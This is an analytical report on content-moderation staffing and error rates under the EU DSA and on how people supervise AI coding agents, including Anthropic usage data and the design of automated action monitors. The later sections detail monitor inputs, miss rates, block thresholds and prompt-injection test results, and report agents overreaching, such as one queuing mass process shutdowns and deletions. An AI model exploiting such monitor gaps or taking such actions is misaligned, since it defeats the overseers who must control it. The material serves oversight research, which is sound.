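The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to report on their moderation every six months. The first reports in a standard format came out in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), by the Danish government research centre Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, compares eight platforms' reports for July to December 2025. The table shows its totals and the decisions per moderator calculated from them.

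| Platform | Decisions per month | Moderators | Decisions per moderator per month | Complaints that led to a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 42.2 million | 3,674 | 11,480 | 46% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 37.1 million | 7,704 | 4,822 | 36% |
| X | 3.4 million | 1,059 | 3,213 | 6% |

The decisions counted are those that platforms took on their own initiative, including removals, limits on visibility and account suspensions, but not action on users' reports of illegal content. The ratio for Meta's two platforms is probably too high, since in mid-2025 Meta also had about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for material, such as nudity, that can be judged without knowing a particular language. X's low reversal rate is also misleading, because about 71% of complaints to X got no decision. When X did decide a complaint, it reversed its original action 21% of the time.

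These ratios measure automation more than human effort. Pinterest reported 30 million decisions a month and 424 moderators. If people had made them all, each moderator would have made more than seven decisions every working minute, so software must have made nearly all of them.

Meta reports, for each type of violation, what share of Facebook removals were automated. The figures cover posts it removed in the EU in the first half of 2025.

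| Reason | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Complaints that led to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16% |
| All, including other reasons | 23.8 million | 81% | 35% |

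Automation took over the easy material first. Spam made up 46% of all removals but about 1% of those left to people. Bullying and violence together made up 9% of all removals but 40% of those left to people, because a threat can use the same words as a joke between friends. A reviewer's average case therefore gets harder as software improves, which the economic models of referral described earlier would predict.

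The DSA also requires platforms to give a reason for each decision in a public database. *Trading nuance for scale* analysed 439 million entries from eight large platforms and found that software had made the vast majority of the decisions. However, the database's records of automation are unreliable. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), X, Facebook and Instagram described automated moderation in their own reports but logged no fully automated decisions in the database.

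### Whether staff grew with volume

TikTok cut its number of EU moderators while its EU audience grew. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) gives 6,287 moderators for the EU in late 2023 and 6,354 in the first half of 2024. By the first half of 2026 there were 3,738, a fall of 41% in two years, according to Social Media Today. *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* (Mobile Marketing Reads) puts the EU audience at 135.9 million in October 2023, and it has since reached 189 million. TikTok went from one moderator per 22,000 EU users to one per 51,000.

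In the second half of 2024, TikTok removed 21.2 million items for breaking its community rules and had 5,807 moderators, according to The Star's *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025). Over the next six months, removals rose by 15% and the staff shrank again. Removals then jumped to 112 million in the second half of 2025, but TikTok was counting comments for the first time, along with advertisements and shop listings, so the jump is weak evidence of a change in workload.

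The two most recent periods are easier to compare. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the automated share of removals rose from 93.8% to 94.1%, and total removals fell to 104 million. Removals involving people therefore fell from about 6.9 million to 6.1 million, or from roughly 15 to 13 per moderator per working day.

At 30 seconds each, 15 removals and about 33 complaints would take less than half an hour of a moderator's day, even if people read every complaint. Moderators presumably spend much of the remaining time on posts that they examine and then leave alone or show to fewer people. The DSA reports count action taken, so they omit reviews that end in no action, which require just as much attention.

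The campaign group Digitalt Ansvar, whose analysis the Danish study cites, found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025, after it relaxed its policies. Staffing barely changed over the same year. Meta's counts of reviewers by language for Facebook and Instagram add up to 7,932 in the first half and 7,815 in the second. A platform can reduce its review workload by enforcing fewer rules, and a supervisor of AI agents can do the same by deciding that more of their actions are acceptable.

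All these headcounts are rough, because platforms may count a moderator who speaks three languages three times and don't have to say how many hours anyone works. Still, the counts by language show where there are few human reviewers. In late 2025, Meta had 2,961 reviewers who spoke Spanish and 1,923 who spoke Portuguese, but three for Estonian, two for Latvian and one for Maltese. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time staff, so some urgent posts in these languages must wait or go to someone who can't read them. TikTok had 1,321 moderators who spoke English and 11 who spoke Danish, down from 27 for Danish in 2023.

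### Appeals as evidence of errors

Platforms can learn about mistakes from appeals with little effort, because users find the errors themselves. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms in the EU reversed almost 50 million decisions over two years, about 30% of those that users appealed. This share can't be used as the error rate for all decisions, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

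Dividing reversals by all decisions gives a better starting point for estimating the error rate. Meta restored 786,034 Facebook posts after complaints in the first half of 2025, equal to 3.3% of the posts it removed. If a quarter of the people whose posts Meta wrongly removed had complained, and Meta had corrected all of those mistakes, the true error rate would be about 13%. Nobody knows what share of them complain, and it probably varies by type of post, since spammers rarely complain but an artist probably will if a nudity filter removes their painting.

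Meta's own indicator is the overturn rate, the share of automated decisions that it later reverses for any reason. It was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For Facebook posts, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The combined rate is lower, probably because it also covers tens of millions of fake accounts whose owners don't appeal.

A low overturn rate doesn't necessarily mean the software is accurate. The rate was 20.6% in Spanish, where Meta had 3,045 reviewers, and 6.4% in Estonian, where it had three. The software may make fewer mistakes in Estonian, or reviewers may correct fewer of them.

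TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were confirmed as correct. If that rate holds for its automated removals, about 2.5 million of them were mistakes. TikTok reversed about seven million decisions after complaints in the same period. The two figures are compatible because the reversals also include suspensions, limits on visibility and decisions by people. The 97.6% therefore overstates the accuracy of TikTok's moderation as a whole.

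Errors can look even rarer when they are measured as a share of all posts rather than of removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people post on Facebook and Instagram worldwide. A quarter earlier, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) said that the company removed less than 1% of posts. If the true figures were just under those limits, about one removal in ten would be a mistake.

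Complaints can also reveal violations that a platform missed, because people who report a post can object when it stays up. Meta received 1.9 million such complaints about Facebook posts and removed the post in 9.8% of cases. Complaints help only if somebody who sees the post dislikes it. Members of a private group who share illegal material with each other won't report it.

Random audits, described earlier, avoid these problems. A second review of 10,000 randomly chosen decisions, at 30 seconds each, takes 83 hours and measures an error rate of 4% to within about 0.4 percentage points. Appeals still help find some errors quickly. If Meta's matching list includes a harmless picture by mistake, the software removes every copy of it, and a sudden cluster of successful appeals can lead engineers to the mistake long before a random sample would.

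### Speed, agreement and accuracy

Content moderators spend little time on each item. In a 2019 investigation for The Verge, Casey Newton described a Facebook contractor in Arizona who reviewed up to 400 items a day, spending less than 30 seconds on each. Paul Barrett of New York University reported in 2020 that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for some three million flagged items a day. That averages 200 items per reviewer, or under two and a half minutes per item in an eight-hour shift.

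Reviewers also make many mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that Facebook's reviewers made the wrong decision in more than one case in ten. Some of these cases have no clear answer. In *Ex Machina* (2017), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon had ten people label each of a large set of Wikipedia comments as a personal attack or not. Agreement was only 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Trained moderators with a detailed rulebook should agree more often than these paid online workers, who had brief instructions, but a second reviewer who disagrees with the first hasn't necessarily found an error.

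Newton's contractor had to meet an accuracy target of 95%, which auditors measured by rechecking a sample of each person's decisions. Small samples make this a poor test of an individual. If an auditor checks 50 decisions a week, a moderator who is right 95% of the time will fall below the target in 46% of weeks by chance, and one who is right 90% of the time will still pass in 11% of weeks. The same checks across a thousand moderators would measure the accuracy of the whole operation very well.

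A target can also change what moderators try to do. Moderators who lose pay or their jobs over disagreements with the auditor have a reason to guess what the auditor would decide. A quota that allows 30 seconds per post gives them a reason not to spend three minutes on a difficult one. Companies publish too little about quotas and accuracy together for outsiders to measure how much a faster pace reduces accuracy.

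### Harm to the reviewers

Ranking content makes review efficient, but it also sends the worst material to a small group of people. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators who were suing the company and its contractor. People who join a lawsuit are more likely than others to be ill, so these diagnoses can't be used to estimate how common the disorder is among moderators.

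In a survey of 213 moderators by Spence and colleagues, more than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and those who saw disturbing material more often reported more distress. The survey questioned moderators only once, so it can't rule out other causes, though the pattern fits the moderators' own accounts. Meta says it requires its contractors to provide psychological support, including a 24-hour helpline.

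Exposure may also affect judgment. Some of Newton's interviewees said colleagues had started to believe the conspiracy videos they were reviewing. If exposure does have this effect, it differs from the vigilance decrement because a half-hour break wouldn't reverse it.

### Replacing moderators with AI

Until recently, software handled clear violations and people reviewed the rest. Language models can now read a post together with the written rules, so companies are using them for cases that used to go to human reviewers. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta said in June 2026 that AI already did half of its content review. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta aims for AI to do more than 90% by the end of the year. That goal covers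 the review workload for certain formats, so it doesn't mean that Meta will dismiss 90% of its reviewers.

Meta's stated reason is quality. It told the Guardian that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). If reviewers still got one case in ten wrong, 13% fewer mistakes would mean an error rate of 8.7%, which is a real improvement but still far too high for a company to stop checking. An average can also hide worse results in particular languages.

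Meta employees gave the Guardian a much less favourable account. They said the systems misunderstand nuance, especially outside English, and that users now find it harder to get a wrong removal corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian passage in which one employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff. These accounts come from a few people in a company that was making large cuts, and Meta's figures come from its own tests. An outside audit could settle much of the dispute by having both the AI and experienced reviewers judge the same random sample of posts.

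TikTok is also dismissing hundreds of moderators as it moves to AI. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes dismissed workers who are contesting the cuts, and concern that having fewer moderators will make the platform less safe. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that TikTok and Meta have both cut moderation teams in Ireland and Spain. The companies are moving some of that work elsewhere instead of automating it, so the fall in European headcount overstates how much human attention AI has saved.

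European regulators have mostly concentrated on whether users can challenge decisions. The DSA lets platforms automate the first decision but requires human involvement in deciding complaints. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's systems for reporting illegal content and contesting decisions break the law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Human review of complaints may be hard to verify. Instagram took a median of 12 minutes to decide a complaint, and the reports used in the Danish study didn't show whether people or software had made the decisions.

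### What carries over to AI agents

A company with many agents can copy much of the moderation pipeline. An automated monitor can allow routine actions, block clearly dangerous ones and send the rest to human reviewers, riskiest first. This triage increases the share of reviewed actions that need intervention, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. Reviewers can also check a random sample of the actions the monitor allowed. The company can test a new monitor by having it log its decisions before it blocks anything, as Meta does.

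Setting the thresholds will be harder for agents than for content moderation. Meta can tune its software on millions of human decisions, but a company whose agents attempt one disastrous action in 10,000 hours will have almost no real examples to learn from. It would have to rely on planted examples or records pooled with other companies.

Appeals can catch an AI agent's mistake only if the mistake hurts somebody who notices it. Customers will complain if the shop's agent refunds too little, but probably not if it refunds too much, and nobody outside the company will see that the agent has switched off a security check. Appeals also come too late for irreversible actions, whereas Meta can restore a wrongly removed post within the hour.

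The biggest difference between moderating posts and supervising agents is how much context the reviewer needs. A moderator can usually judge a post from the post itself, perhaps with the conversation around it, so 30 seconds can be enough. An agent's action may make sense only to someone who knows the hours of work before it, like the harmless-looking request to send report.csv in the experiment described earlier. If a monitor escalates 1% of the steps in the 480-step payment job, the engineer has about five cases to review. If each takes ten minutes because she has to read what led up to it, she spends 50 minutes instead of the two and a half she would spend at 30 seconds each.

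An agent run ten times as long produces ten times as many escalations, and if the history behind each one is also ten times as long, total reading time grows a hundredfold, to more than 80 hours. Content moderation workloads grow only in proportion to the number of posts, because later posts take no longer to review than earlier ones. For agent review to scale similarly, a company would have to give reviewers a short, accurate account of the history behind each action, or divide long jobs into parts that a reviewer can judge separately.

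## Usage records of how people supervise AI agents at work

Anthropic has published unusually detailed records of how people supervise agents at work. It can log what happens in Claude Code and has also studied its own employees. The people in these records have more at stake than the volunteers in most experiments, because the work is their own. The logs show when they typed, clicked or interrupted the agent, but not whether they were reading.

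### How long agents work between human inputs

Most stretches of agent work are short. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the previous few months. The longest turns changed much more. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and the new users brought different work.

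The length rose smoothly, whereas better models alone should have made it jump with each release. Anthropic concludes that the increase came partly from users learning to trust the agent with more, and that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. The smooth rise is only weak evidence for this, because people switching to a new model at different times would also smooth out a jump.

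Median turn length is a poor indicator of which turns take up most of the agent's running time. One 45-minute turn takes as long as sixty 45-second turns, and the user is much more likely to be doing something else during the long turn.

People also give fewer instructions per session than they used to, and each one leaves more to check. Among Anthropic's own staff, human turns per session fell from 6.2 in February 2025 to 4.1 in August, while the typical streak of tool calls grew from 9.8 to 21.2, according to the charts in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. For users in general, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports about four turns in a typical session, each setting off around ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. At 250 words per minute, reading the output of one turn would take almost ten minutes, and reading the output of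 all four would take 38.

### More delegation and more interruption

Claude Code users who have completed fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in how people supervise. Suppose the agent in the payment job starts editing the wrong folder. A new user who approves every step refuses the edit, and the log records a rejected prompt. An experienced user who has turned the prompts off notices the edit and stops the agent, which is recorded as an interruption. Both users make the same correction, but the new user also has to approve every harmless step before it.

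Other explanations fit the same numbers. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. They are also an unusual group. The approval figures cover only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent may have quit long before that. The 91% of turns that experienced users don't interrupt also include some they watched closely and some they ignored.

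Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. This is compatible with a rising interruption rate, which is measured per turn. For example, interrupting 5% of 60 turns means three interruptions, while interrupting 9% of 30 turns means an average of 2.7. Over the same months, the success rate on the hardest internal tasks doubled, so neglect is a less likely reason for the fall, though Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded. In a survey that year, Anthropic's staff typically said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

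People are also less involved in complex tasks when they use agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. Claude classified 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as changing a line of code, as involving a person, compared with 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes classified an action as involving a person when it didn't. Questions from the agent may partly compensate for the lower involvement. In Claude Code, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased with complexity faster than users' interruptions did.

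Users also seem to achieve more with the same amount of attention when they know the subject. In the study of 400,000 sessions, an instruction from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. When sessions ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success in 15% of them and novices in 4%. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, while other users abandoned 5% to 7%.

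An expert here is someone who understands the task, whether or not they can program. Anthropic's example is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. One weakness of the comparison is that Claude rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. It counted a user correcting Claude more than Claude corrected them as a sign of expertise, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

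### Which requests people refuse

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic interprets the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex. The rate alone can't establish this, because most commands are harmless. If five in a thousand prompts are harmful, a user who approves 97% of the thousand refuses 30, which could include all five harmful ones or none. Only a test with known dangerous commands, like the one with 1,053 testers described earlier, can tell these cases apart.

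People also reject plans that contain no mistake, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes either. It suggests that planning takes up a fair amount of their attention. If users rejected revised plans as often as first versions, they would read an average of 1.6 plans before any work began.

Many people have also turned off some or all permission prompts. In June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. These rules often allow more than they appear to. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off, which is unsafe in most situations according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The 97% approval rate therefore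 covers only the prompts that people hadn't turned off, and people who still see prompts may be more cautious than the rest.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions now that an automated monitor judges its actions by default. Removing prompts lengthens these gaps whether or not anyone is watching, so the figure measures how convenient Claude is to use rather than how closely people supervise it.

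### Six agent hours for every employee hour

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studied Anthropic's workforce using employment records, usage logs, calendars, surveys and interviews with 17 employees. By August 2026, interactive agents, which employees start and direct themselves, worked six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1.

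These ratios depend on how the study counts hours. A Korean summary by 박정환, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), gives the definitions. Employee hours are the number of staff times 40 hours a week. Agent hours are the time an agent spends generating output and using tools, including any subagents' time but excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. One session that splits its work among twelve subagents for half an hour counts as six agent hours, so a ratio of six doesn't mean that each employee directs six agents at once.

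The ratio of agent hours to working hours limits the attention share. Employees who spent all their working time supervising could give only one hour to every six agent hours, or 17%, and researchers only 5%. If they worked 60 hours a week instead of 40, the limits would be 25% and 8%. Actual shares must be lower, because people also have meetings and work of their own.

The maximum supervision people can give each agent hour has fallen fast. Agents first worked more hours than employees in March 2026, but that count included agents running without direct supervision. Employees could still have given an hour of attention to every interactive agent hour then, but five months later they could not. These figures are company averages at two dates and reflect more agents as well as longer runs, so they don't establish that a longer run needs proportionally less supervision.

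### What the waiting time means

Agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck on what agents produce.

Some agents may be waiting because their users have gone home, rather than because those users are overloaded. An agent given an hour's work at 5 pm finishes at 6 and waits until 9 the next morning, so it spends 94% of the session waiting. If the 30-minute cut-off for agent hours also applies to the 80% figure, it removes those nights and most long meetings. Otherwise, nights and weekends could account for much of the total.

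Short waits are ambiguous too, because they include the time people spend reading the output and deciding what to do next. If someone spends three minutes reading and replying after every 45-second turn, the agent is waiting 80% of the time even though she is giving it her full attention. She spends that waiting time supervising, so shortening it could mean she checks less.

*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) also points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs far less than an idle engineer, so a company may reasonably prefer to have agents wait for people. Waiting is a problem only if faster answers would lead to more useful work.

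The interviews are better evidence that some people are overloaded. The title of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, comes from one employee's description of the job. An engineer whom Hochstein quotes compared agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. When every request looks equally urgent, the person has to open each one to find out whether it matters. At least one attempted remedy uses an agent to triage other agents' requests. Seventeen interviews can't establish how common overload is, though.

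Two other measurements would be more informative than the 80% figure. The time a request waits during working hours before anyone opens it would indicate whether people have too many agents. The time they then spend on the request would closely approximate their supervisory attention.

### Reading a week of agent output

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long it would take employees to read everything their agents write. They counted every four tokens as three words and supposed that people read 250 words a minute. The first two columns of figures come from Hochstein's account, except for the engineering and research percentage, which is calculated here in the same way. The last column shows how much of this text an employee would cover by reading for ten hours a week.

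| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week | Coverage from ten hours' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 83% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 38% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 2.4% |

The last row amounts to about 6.4 million words per person per week, which would take two and a half weeks to read around the clock.

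These estimates could be too low or too high. A speed of 250 words per minute suits ordinary prose, but someone looking for mistakes in code or a contract has to read much more slowly. But an agent's output also includes commands and drafts that it later replaces, and a reviewer can judge the finished work without reading all of those. If only 5% of the engineers' output ended up in finished code, and they read it at a fifth of the assumed speed, reviewing it would still take 106 hours a week.

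Engineers therefore can't be reading most of what their agents write, and probably not all of the finished code either. They must rely on tests, summaries, other agents or checking only part of the work. In marketing, one person can still read everything. A company that sets the same review rule for both departments will either require more reading than its engineers can do or give up a check that its marketing staff can easily do.

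### The work of managing agents

Some of the time agents save goes into managing them. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, the share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to what the study calls meta-work rose from about 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Meta-work includes writing reusable instructions, planning and reviewing the work of other agents, building dashboards to monitor them and documenting how to work with them. Infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29%.

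These figures are shares of sessions, not of working hours. If the total number of sessions doubled over the same period, the number of meta-work sessions more than quadrupled. The sorting is also rough, because an automated classifier did it from 2,000 one-line summaries, which may not show what each session was for.

Meta-work includes building tools, which staff do once, and planning and reviewing each agent's work, which takes more time whenever there is more work. A dashboard that takes eight hours to build and saves ten minutes of checking per run makes up for its build time after 48 runs, and every later run is a net saving. Meta-work's share should eventually fall if most of the increase comes from building such tools, but it could keep rising with the number of agents if the increase comes mostly from review. 华尔街见闻 attributes the growth mainly to managing agents, including writing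 specifications for groups of agents, arranging for agents to review each other and monitoring their progress. That sounds more like recurring work, although a good specification or an automated review can be reused.

Employees have less time to supervise agents than a 40-hour week suggests. The median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and technical staff who don't manage anyone spend 16% more. The company tripled in size over that year, which probably explains part of the increase. The agents may also contribute, since people whose agents produce more have more decisions to make together.

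Junior staff also fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. Junior staff would normally learn to review by doing routine work, so the drop fits Catalini and colleagues' worry about the future supply of experts, but it is too early to tell whether Anthropic will run short.

### Supervision at other companies

Anthropic is an extreme case because its staff build the models, get them early and feel pressure to use them for everything. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 other companies. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around it. This suggests that the changes in Anthropic's own workforce aren't unique to an AI developer. But all these companies are Claude customers, and the interviews don't measure how much time people spend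 checking AI's work.

Vorwerck's accounts of three customers give more detail about daily supervision. They are promotional, so they probably describe people for whom the product worked well. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, the engineer Kai Zhou usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. Developers in the *ParallelPilot* interviews most often reported a similar number, three agents.

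Zhou once started an agent at 10 pm that ran until 5 am and left him three proposed code changes to review. If each review took 20 minutes, his attention share for the seven-hour run would be 14%. Runs like this suit tasks where the agent can measure its progress with a score, such as reducing the errors that an evaluation finds in the driving software. The score replaces much of the guidance a person would give, but someone still has to check that the agent improved the software and not just the score.

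Engineers at all three companies still approve some actions themselves. Zhou reviews what Claude writes about a colleague's code before it goes out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let the monitor approve messages or emails to other people. At Gusto, which sells business software, Chad Kunsman checks every action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. He weighs the time he would save against how likely a mistake is and how bad it could be. The cost models described earlier use essentially the same rule, although none of these engineers reports calculating it.

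According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure can't be converted into an attention share, because a change counts as needing a human whether someone corrected one line or rewrote half of it. It also isn't comparable with Anthropic's six-to-one ratio. Both could be true of the same company if people worked on nearly every change but spent only a few minutes on each.

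### Whether the supervision was good enough

Logs of approvals, interruptions and hours don't contain mistakes nobody noticed, so they can't show whether the supervision was adequate. They can also omit good supervision. Anthropic notes that an agent that appears to act alone may have a person reviewing its work later, in a system Anthropic can't observe.

In *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, Wilmers and colleagues tested code quality indirectly by comparing how often engineers deleted or reverted code written by agents and code written by hand. The rates were similar when they matched the code by employee, month and folder. This is evidence that people were not accepting much worse code from agents than they would write themselves.

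The study's deletion counts are weaker evidence that engineers were catching the agents' mistakes. Engineers delete faulty code only if somebody notices the fault, and a security hole can go unnoticed for far longer than the 90 days the counts cover. Engineers may also have written the trickiest code in each folder themselves and left the easier code to agents.

Even if the error rate stays the same, the number of errors also rises with output. Engineers now make 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as in December 2025. If 1% of commits are faulty, an engineer who makes 20 a month produces one faulty commit every five months. At 102 a month, she produces about one every month and has less time to check each commit.

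The logs don't show how often reviewers miss faults. Anthropic or its customers could estimate this by having experienced engineers re-examine a random sample of accepted changes, without telling them who or what wrote each one. At two hours per change, a sample of 100 would take 200 hours. If 20 of those changes contained a fault that the original reviewer had missed, the true share among all accepted changes would probably be between 12% and 28%.

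## How AI developers and regulators divide checking between software and people

A developer with thousands of agents can't have people look at every action, so software does most of the checking. Developers limit what an agent can reach, run an automated monitor on its actions, search its logs afterwards and escalate a few cases to a person. People spend most of their checking time on those cases, and the number of cases depends on how well the earlier steps work.

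### Limits on what an agent can reach

A sandbox is an environment that gives an agent access only to the files, programs and websites its operator has chosen. In the payment job, the engineer could give the agent a test copy of the shop and no password for the live database. Then nobody has to watch for a command that wipes the customer records, because the agent can't reach them however long it runs.

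People do the work of setting the sandbox's boundary. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation. When too many ordinary actions need review, *Auto-review*, OpenAI's manual for the monitor in its coding agent Codex, advises users to adjust the boundary first, for example by letting the agent write to one more scratch folder, instead of teaching the monitor to keep approving the same requests. One such change can remove the need to review thousands of later requests.

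A limit can also apply to a kind of action. Claude Code's auto mode, the monitor that now checks the agent's actions by default, is designed never to approve certain "hard denies," such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do one of these things has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

### A monitor on each risky action

Auto mode first sorts actions by fixed rules. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so those actions go ahead, as do any that the user has specifically allowed. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them later. Everything else goes to the monitor, including running system commands, making web requests, using outside tools and starting subagents.

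The monitor is itself an AI model. It receives the user's instructions and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, and the tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. Without this information, the monitor can't tell, for example, whether an agent that cancels a computing job looked up the job's name or made it up.

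Each check has up to two stages. The model first decides quickly whether to block the action, leaning towards blocking, and reasons through the case only if it decided to block. Anthropic tested both stages on real actions by its staff's agents, on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
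|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage cuts false alarms from 85 to four per thousand harmless actions, but more than doubles the amount of overreach that gets through. The earlier example was an agent that attempts one disastrous action per 10,000 hours, at a company that accepts a 1% risk. At these miss rates, the company could run the agent for about 1,500 hours with the first stage alone, but only about 590 hours with both. Anthropic accepted this loss of protection to avoid interruptions. OpenAI made a similar tradeoff in the software that reviews its own code, reasoning that people bypass slow or noisy checks.

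With 52 cases, the true miss rate for overreach could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change isn't permission to overwrite its history. In other tests, the monitor missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers, and 7% of a set of artificial attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Anthropic had already used some of those attacks to improve the monitor. These rates depend on the mix of cases, so none of them is the miss rate for the payment job.

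When the monitor blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If no user is available because the agent is running inside another program, the run ends.

Three blocks in a row are unlikely to be separate accidents, so they are a useful sign that the agent keeps trying to do something the monitor won't allow. On a long run, however, false alarms alone can reach the limit of 20 blocks. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that does nothing wrong will reach it after about 5,000 checked actions, or 42 hours at the payment job's pace if every step goes through the monitor. If the count then restarted, a person would have to step in about every 42 hours, so this part of her workload would grow in proportion to run length.

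The fallback also brings back the approval prompts that most testers clicked through. A user who has just seen three blocks in a row has more reason to read the next prompt than the testers did. Anthropic's advice that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves still applies in auto mode.

The monitor has stopped some serious mistakes. Anthropic reports that in one long internal session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of running software and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. In the same announcement, Anthropic gives weaker evidence from Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a block. At a 0.4% false alarm rate, a session with 26 harmless checked actions has a 10% chance of a block, so all of Gusto's blocks could be false alarms.

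OpenAI's monitor for Codex is also called Auto-review. It reviews only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary, and approves around 99% of them. According to OpenAI, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. If both modes face the same requests, then of every 200 that would have gone to a person, the monitor rejects about two. The agent finds another way around one of those, and the other reaches the person. Like auto mode, Auto-review stops a run after repeated rejections.

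Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested how well the two systems resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but this is weak evidence of how well Anthropic's monitor works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against recent Claude models with no monitor. Auto-review cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol by about two thirds, from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

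Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, names automated monitoring of a model's explicit reasoning as a first safeguard against a model that might undermine human control. The framework doesn't specify what share of cases must go to human reviewers or how quickly they must review them.

### Review of finished work and old logs

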